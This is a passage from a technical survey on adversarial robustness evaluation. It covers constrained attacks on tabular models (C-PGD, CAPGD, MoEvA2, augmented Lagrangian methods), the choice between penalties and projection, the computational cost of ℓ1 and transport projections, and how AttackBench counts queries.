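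### Records that must obey rules

Tables present a different difficulty. A loan application lists the amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$, the number of months $T$ and the instalment $I$, which must satisfy

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is 332.14. An attack that lowers the instalment to 300 and changes nothing else creates an impossible record. Other rules keep some features constant, limit others to a range, or require whole numbers or categories. Attacks designed for images ignore these rules. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), one such attack on network-traffic data produced values as high as 247,739 in a column that should contain only codes for a connection's state.

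Fixed ranges for each feature define a box, which is convex, but rules that link features often define a non-convex set. Suppose a record contains a debt, an income and their ratio. The records (2, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 0.5) are both valid, but their midpoint, (2, 3, 0.75), is not, because 2/3 is about 0.67. Non-convexity also rules out Frank–Wolfe, which relies on averages of permitted points being permitted.

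### C-PGD: from rules to penalties

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, first tried ordinary PGD followed by a mathematical solver. After PGD produced a record that fooled the model, the solver searched for a nearby one that satisfied all the rules and stayed within the perturbation limit. Sometimes the solver found no such record, and when it did find one, the model classified it correctly because the solver did not take the model into account.

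Their own attack, constrained PGD (C-PGD), includes the rules in the search. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of several values | distance to the nearest of them |
| Both of two rules hold | sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules holds | smaller of their penalties |

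C-PGD then maximises the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties. Only the convex penalties contribute to the gradient. A repair function deals with the other rules by changing features directly.

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks for two data sets. LCLD contains loan applications with 47 features and 10 rules linking them. CTU-13 contains network traffic with 756 features and 360 such rules, and the task is to detect botnets. The last column gives the share of records for which a single altered version both satisfied the rules and fooled the model.

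| Data set | Attack | Obeyed the rules | Fooled the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| LCLD | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| LCLD | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

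MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm from the same paper, combines and mutates a population of altered records, selecting for low penalties, small changes and misclassification. Its success shows that valid adversarial examples were plentiful but C-PGD failed to find them. Raising C-PGD's iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 increased its success rate on LCLD only to 10.75%. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failures on CTU-13 to the 360 penalties, whose gradients can point in opposing directions.

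### A better search with the same penalties

Much of C-PGD's weakness came from its search method. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) kept the penalties but added momentum, Auto-PGD's step-size rules and a second run from a random start. Their attack, CAPGD, also repairs the record after every step by recomputing any feature that a rule sets equal to a formula, such as the loan instalment. Gradient steps alone would almost never satisfy such an equation exactly.

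The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for one network per data set, chosen to show the range of results. The URL data set concerns phishing links, and WiDS concerns the survival of intensive-care patients.

| Data set and network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | Seconds, CAPGD / MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 / 50 |
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 1 / 75 |
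| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5 / 77 |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 7 / 157 |

CAPGD still failed on all five CTU-13 networks, while MoEvA2 reduced the accuracy of one to zero. Simonetto and colleagues therefore recommend running CAPGD first and using the slower MoEvA2 only on records where CAPGD fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses both CAPGD alone and this combination to attack newer, general-purpose models for tabular data.

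Repair and projection can undo each other. C-PGD repairs the record and then projects it onto the norm ball, which can break a feature rule again. CAPGD projects first, so the repair can move the record back outside the ball.

Some attacks still rely on solvers. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies CaFA, an attack that adapts PGD to each type of feature and then uses a solver to check the resulting record against rules mined from the data. If it breaks any rules, CaFA projects it onto them by relaxing the constraints on certain features.

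### Constrained Adversarial Perturbation

C-PGD gives every penalty a fixed weight of 1, so it will keep breaking a rule if that raises the model's loss faster than the penalties. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, adjust the weights during the search. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that obeys every feature rule and fools the model, and it treats misclassification as one more rule. It minimises an augmented Lagrangian,

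$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_j\Big(\lambda_j\zeta_j+\tfrac12\rho_j\zeta_j^2\Big),\qquad \zeta_j=\max\{v_j,\,-\lambda_j/\rho_j\}.$$

$v_j$ is the amount by which the record breaks rule $j$, and it is negative if the record satisfies the rule with a margin. After each gradient step on $\delta$, the attack adds $\rho_j\zeta_j$ to the multiplier $\lambda_j$, so the multiplier rises while the record breaks the rule and returns to zero once the record satisfies it with a margin. The attack also raises $\rho_j$ at intervals, up to a maximum.

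The multiplier corrects the violation that a squared penalty alone leaves. Suppose each unit of violation $v$ lowers the rest of the objective by 1, and $\rho$ is 10. With a squared penalty alone, the attack minimises $-v+5v^2$ and settles at a violation of 0.1. A larger $\rho$ would shrink the violation but never remove it. With the multiplier, the first update raises $\lambda$ from 0 to $10\times0.1=1$. The objective becomes $-v+v+5v^2$, which is lowest at zero violation.

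Nishad and colleagues compared the attack with MoEvA2 on five data sets, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.4. IDS and IoMT contain network traffic, and SWaT and WADI contain sensor readings from water plants. The longer runs used 625 iterations instead of 300, and MoEvA2's population was ten times as large.

| Data set | Success, short runs: new attack / MoEvA2 | Success, long runs: new attack / MoEvA2 | Milliseconds per iteration, long runs |
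|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 45.2% / 19.4% | 56.6% / 69.4% | 326 / 2,030 |
| IDS | 83.8% / 63.4% | 94.4% / 95.6% | 7.6 / 554 |
| IoMT | 97.8% / 95.2% | 97.4% / 97.0% | 6.9 / 589 |
| SWaT | 91.2% / 89.0% | 90.4% / 90.0% | 5.3 / 572 |
| WADI | 25.6% / 3.8% | 28.8% / 28.0% | 5.8 / 574 |

The new attack's main advantage is speed. With enough computation, MoEvA2 caught up with it on three data sets and outperformed it on LCLD and, narrowly, on IDS. The experiments leave out C-PGD and CAPGD, the closest competitors, so they do not show whether the augmented Lagrangian is better than CAPGD's simpler penalties and repairs.

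A second version finds one universal perturbation that works on many records. It succeeded on 58.3% of unseen IDS records after 7 seconds of computation. ConAML, an earlier method limited to linear rules, took 415 seconds and succeeded on 10.3%. On LCLD, the new method succeeded on only 2.9% of records and ConAML on none, perhaps because a single change can rarely satisfy non-linear rules on many loans.

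### Penalty or projection

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried both projection and a penalty on the same constraint set. They limited the LPIPS distance between two images, which compares the images' network activations and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. One attack takes PGD steps with an approximate projection, and the other penalizes distance beyond the limit and searches for a suitable penalty weight. On their most robust ImageNet-100 model, accuracy was 29.2% under the projection attack and 2.4% under the penalty attack. The projection attack also approximates its gradient step, so the projection may not account for the whole gap.

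A penalty needs only the gradient of each rule, whatever the shape of the set, and it lets the search cross forbidden regions on the way to permitted ones. These advantages matter little on a plain box, as the results for CGD suggested. But the attacker has to set the penalty weights and can't assume that the input from an arbitrary step is valid.

The final check therefore matters more than it does with projection, and the studies differ in how strict they are:

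- **D2B:** Xu and colleagues measured how many finished images stayed within the limit, but their success rate includes images that did not.
- **LPIPS attacks:** Laidlaw and colleagues end the penalty attack with a projection. A faster version for training omits it, and they consider that version unusable for evaluation.
- **C-PGD and CAPGD:** A success must obey the rules and fool the model at once. In the 2024 tests, an invalid record counts as correctly classified. An earlier version of that work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), accepts a record only if every penalty is zero.
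- **Constrained Adversarial Perturbation:** Nishad and colleagues also count a success only if every rule holds, and keep the best perturbation from the whole run.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports robust accuracy and the total squared violation separately. A small average violation is useful for comparing attacks, but a bank's software might still reject every record.

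Even a strict check can test only the rules on its list. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) warns that incomplete rules can let invalid examples through. For the two water plants, Nishad and colleagues had no list of physical rules, so they used linear relationships learned from normal sensor readings. A successful attack on these plants satisfies those relationships but can still contain readings that the plant might never produce.

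## What each projection costs

Using a penalty instead of projecting saves little time for most perturbation sets, because each attack step also needs a forward and backward pass through the network, which usually takes far longer than the projection. Besides the time each projection takes, it matters how many the attack needs and how much weaker the attack becomes if the projection is only approximate.

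### Operations and memory

A network's layers determine its operation count. WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 model, has 21 convolutions that each take about 236 million multiplications. Including the smaller layers, a forward pass takes about 5.2 billion. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion. The backward pass to the input takes roughly as many multiplications as the forward pass.

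The table compares these figures with rough counts for one projection. Each image has $n$ = 3,072 coordinates in CIFAR-10 and 150,528 in ImageNet. In the table's transport rows, mass stays within its colour channel, and the counts include only the comparisons used to sort the rows of the transport plan during 15 rounds of dual projection. The last column gives the size of the largest array for one image, at four bytes per number.

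| Projection | Operations | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Memory, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $2n$ | 6,144 | 301,056 | 12 KB / 0.6 MB |
| ℓ2 rescaling | about $2n$ | 6,144 | 301,056 | 12 KB / 0.6 MB |
| ℓ1 or simplex threshold, by sorting | about $n\log_2 n$ | 36,000 | 2.6 million | 12 KB / 0.6 MB |
| ℓ1 or simplex threshold, 30 rounds of bisection | about $120n$ | 370,000 | 18 million | 12 KB / 0.6 MB |
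| Transport plan, 5 × 5 windows | $15\times 25n\log_2 25$ | 5.3 million | 260 million | 0.3 MB / 15 MB |
| Full transport plan | $15\times \frac{n^2}{3}\log_2\frac n3$ | 470 million | 1.8 trillion | 13 MB / 30 GB |
| Network, forward and backward | – | 10 billion | 8 billion | – |

The full transport plan on ImageNet is the only one that takes more operations than the network, about 220 times as many. One ImageNet channel has 50,176 pixels, so a full plan has about 2.5 billion entries. Using 5 × 5 windows reduces this to about 1.25 million. For a batch of 128 images with three channels each, the full plans would take up 3.9 TB and the windowed plans 1.9 GB.

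An ImageNet image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so clipping it takes 49 times as many operations. A full transport plan has 49², or 2,401, times as many entries.

Few projections are as simple as ℓ2 rescaling. Yu notes that the Euclidean ball is the only convex set whose projection always just rescales the input.

### Finding the threshold by sorting

Projecting onto an ℓ1 ball means finding the amount $\lambda$ to subtract from every magnitude. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) reduces this to projecting the absolute values onto a simplex, the set of non-negative lists with a fixed sum, and then restoring the signs. Some attacks on text also use simplex projection, because they relax each word or word fragment to a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

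The simplest algorithm sorts the magnitudes in descending order, $u_1\ge u_2\ge\dots$, and computes a candidate threshold for each position $j$. With a budget of $B$,

$$\lambda_j=\frac1j\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{j}u_i-B\Big).$$

The threshold $\lambda_j$ would be correct if exactly the $j$ largest coordinates stayed above zero. The projection uses the $\lambda_j$ with the largest $j$ for which $u_j>\lambda_j$.

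Suppose a gradient step proposes the perturbation (0.5, −0.9, 0.1, 0.4, −0.2) and the budget is 0.9.

| Position | Sorted magnitude | Running sum | Candidate threshold | Magnitude above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.275 | no |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.24 | no |

The threshold is 0.3. Subtracting it and restoring the signs gives (0.2, −0.6, 0, 0.1, 0), which uses the whole budget.

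### Finding it without a full sort

The threshold depends only on which coordinates stay above zero, not on their order. Duchi and colleagues therefore also give a method that picks a magnitude at random and tests whether it is above the threshold. If it is, every larger magnitude is too, so the method adds them all to a running sum and continues with the smaller ones. If it isn't, the method discards the smaller magnitudes. The expected time is proportional to $n$ when the magnitudes are all different.

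Ties can make this method much slower. In the published version, a round that tests a zero may remove only that zero, and sparse ℓ1 perturbations are mostly zeros. Discarding all values equal to the tested one fixes this. *A filtered bucket-clustering method for projection onto the simplex* instead groups values into buckets, which keeps the worst-case running time proportional to $n$.

The best-known fast method is one that Laurent Condat published in 2016. Secchin and Silva (2026), in *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem*, describe how it updates its estimate of the threshold after reading each value, without waiting for the end of a pass. On the example above, it works like this:

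1. Read 0.5. The estimate is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.
2. Read 0.9, which is above the estimate. Keeping both values raises the estimate to (1.4 − 0.9)/2 = 0.25.
3. Read 0.1 and discard it, because it is below 0.25.
4. Read 0.4 and keep it. The estimate rises to (1.8 − 0.9)/3 = 0.3.
5. Read 0.2 and discard it.

A second pass compares the three remaining values with 0.3. All are larger, so the search ends. The estimate never exceeds the true threshold, so discarding any value below the estimate is safe.

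### Bisection and Newton steps

The image range or a limit on each coordinate complicates the sorting method, because a coordinate can stop at its upper limit as well as at zero. The total change is still a decreasing, piecewise linear function of $\lambda$, so a direct search for $\lambda$ works. Shirian and colleagues use bisection for their joint limit.

With the same perturbation and budget, suppose no coordinate can change by more than 0.5. The threshold must lie between 0 and 0.9. Bisection tries the middle of the interval, adds up the clipped changes, and keeps the upper half if the total exceeds the budget or the lower half if it doesn't. It tries 0.45, 0.225, 0.338, 0.281 and 0.253, approaching the correct value of 0.25.

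Newton's method also uses the slope. At $\lambda=0$, the clipped changes add up to 1.7, which is 0.8 too much. Four of them would shrink as $\lambda$ rises, so the next estimate is 0.8/4 = 0.2. At $\lambda=0.2$, the total is 1.0, which is 0.1 too much, and only two changes would still shrink, so the next estimate is 0.2 + 0.1/2 = 0.25, which is exact. In Secchin and Silva's tests with upper and lower limits, Newton's method took about six iterations on average, even with 100 million coordinates.

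Bisection with a fixed number of rounds is inaccurate if that number is too small. If the search starts from an interval of length 1, ten rounds leave an error of up to about 0.001 in $\lambda$. With 2,000 coordinates strictly between zero and their limits, the total change could then be wrong by 2, a tenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 20. Twenty rounds reduce the error in the total change to 0.002. Taking $\lambda$ from the upper end of the final interval keeps the total change within the budget.

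### Which methods suit a GPU

Condat's method is hard to run in parallel because each decision depends on the previous one. In bisection and Newton's method, every coordinate uses the same $\lambda$, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute all the changes at once and add them up. Fixed-round bisection also suits batches because every image goes through the same operations, with no delay for images that converge slowly. Sorting also works on batches because GPU libraries can sort many rows in one call.

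Secchin and Silva timed their Newton code on single vectors, using one thread of an AMD EPYC 9254 processor and an Nvidia A100 GPU. The table gives median times in milliseconds, with the GPU times calculated from their reported speed ratios. The last two columns cover a more general problem in which each coordinate has a lower and an upper limit.

| Coordinates | Simplex, CPU | Simplex, GPU | With limits, CPU | With limits, GPU |
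|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.007 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 41 | 0.9 |

For a single CIFAR-10 image, a CPU thread would compute the simplex projection more than a hundred times faster than the GPU. But on the GPU, a thousand times as many coordinates take less than three times as long, so most of the GPU's time must be fixed overhead. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has 393,216 coordinates, and projecting them together should take only slightly longer than projecting one image. An attack already keeps its images on the GPU, so using the CPU would also mean moving data back and forth at every step.

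The CPU version of the simplex code uses Condat's first pass to get a good starting estimate. The GPU version uses a simpler formula and needs up to five times as many iterations. Starting from the previous projection can also save time, because successive points in an attack are similar. Secchin and Silva tested this outside adversarial attacks. It helped a good deal in a test where the solution was sparse, but not in one where nearly all coordinates were non-zero and kept changing.

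### The share of an attack's running time

Measurements on whole attacks give a better idea of how much projection matters. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) timed many attacks on an Nvidia V100 GPU. The table gives its times in seconds for about 1,000 steps of the AdvLib library's Auto-PGD on five CIFAR-10 models. Each figure appears to be for one batch of 128 images.

| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Extra time for ℓ1 over ℓ∞ |
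|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 263.7 | 263.1 | 274.9 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 278.2 | 277.3 | 284.2 | 6.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 45.6 | 45.8 | 53.0 | 7.4 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 37.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 7.0 |
| Certified defence | 4.4 | 4.1 | 11.0 | 6.6 |

Clipping and ℓ2 rescaling take almost the same time. The ℓ1 attack takes 6 to 11 seconds longer, or roughly 6 to 11 milliseconds per step, regardless of the network's size. That is 4% of the running time on the undefended WideResNet, but it makes the attack on the certified model take two and a half times as long. Some of the extra time goes on other parts of the ℓ1 attack, such as selecting the coordinates with the largest gradients, so the projection itself adds less time than these figures.

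Even so, 4% is far more than you would expect from the operation counts. Sorting 3,072 numbers takes less than a hundred-thousandth as many operations as running the WideResNet. But GPUs are built for the large matrix multiplications inside a network, while sorting and clipping spend much of their time moving data and starting small jobs.

With a simple enough model, the projection can take more computation than the gradient. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) trains linear models with $p$ features to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and projects the model's parameters, not its inputs, onto a set defined by an ℓ1 norm. Computing the gradient from one training example takes on the order of $p$ operations, while the projection takes on the order of $p\log p$.

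### How AttackBench counts queries

A step can take more work in one attack than in another, though researchers often compare attacks by their number of steps. AttackBench counts each forward pass and each backward pass as one query and allows 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. A wrapper around the model tracks and enforces this limit, so the attack's code stays unchanged. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, which stops the search without crashing the program. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation found so far.

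Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They scored each attack by plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size and comparing the result with an ideal attack, which uses the smallest successful perturbation any attack found for each image. A score of 100% matches the ideal.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the untargeted version 97.5%. With an ℓ1 limit, PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) scored highest at 93.2%, followed by ℓ1-APGD at 90.9%. On ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD scored slightly higher than PDPGD, 98% to 97.3%, but took 1,086 seconds instead of 339. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size.

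The implementation often mattered more than the choice of attack. For ℓ1 limits on CIFAR-10, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of Auto-PGD scored only about 26%. Its five default restarts, compared with the original's single run, used up its queries before it could search for smaller perturbations. Some versions of FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough.

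### What query counts leave out

A query count doesn't measure work done outside the model, including the projection. On the certified model, AdvLib's Auto-PGD used 1,988 queries and took 4.4 seconds. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of the Carlini and Wagner attack used 1,947 queries but took 392 seconds.

Query counts also don't reflect how well an implementation handles batches. On the undefended WideResNet, the original ℓ∞ Auto-PGD took 711.5 seconds and AdvLib's version took 263.7, even though the original used slightly fewer queries. When Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on one image at a time, the five best ℓ∞ attacks all took about 9 to 12 seconds, so most of the gap probably comes from batching. AttackBench needs a separate perturbation limit for each image to find the smallest successful perturbation. AdvLib can set these separate limits within a batch, but the other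 libraries can't.

Query counts are still useful because they don't depend on the hardware. When the network is large and the projection is simple, they also track the running time of well-written code fairly closely. When the network is small or the perturbation set is defined by a transport limit, an evaluator should also report running time and peak memory.

### Fewer projections and weaker ones

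Ordinary PGD projects once per step, while Auto-PGD projects twice per step after the first because of its momentum. Extra steps and restarts add both projections and model passes, so the attack takes longer but the share of time spent on projection stays the same. Stopping when the attack starts repeating itself saves projections and model passes.

Approximate projections can save little or no time. Under an ℓ1 budget, the exact projection takes about as long as projecting onto the ball and then clipping, because both require finding a threshold. For limits on Wasserstein distance, dual projection is more accurate than projected Sinkhorn and usually faster.

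Enforcing a limit only once, at the end of the attack, would save nearly all the projection time, which on a WideResNet is at most about 4% of the running time. But in the CIFAR-10 test by Shirian and colleagues, enforcing the limit on each coordinate only at the end roughly halved the success rate of ℓ1-APGD.
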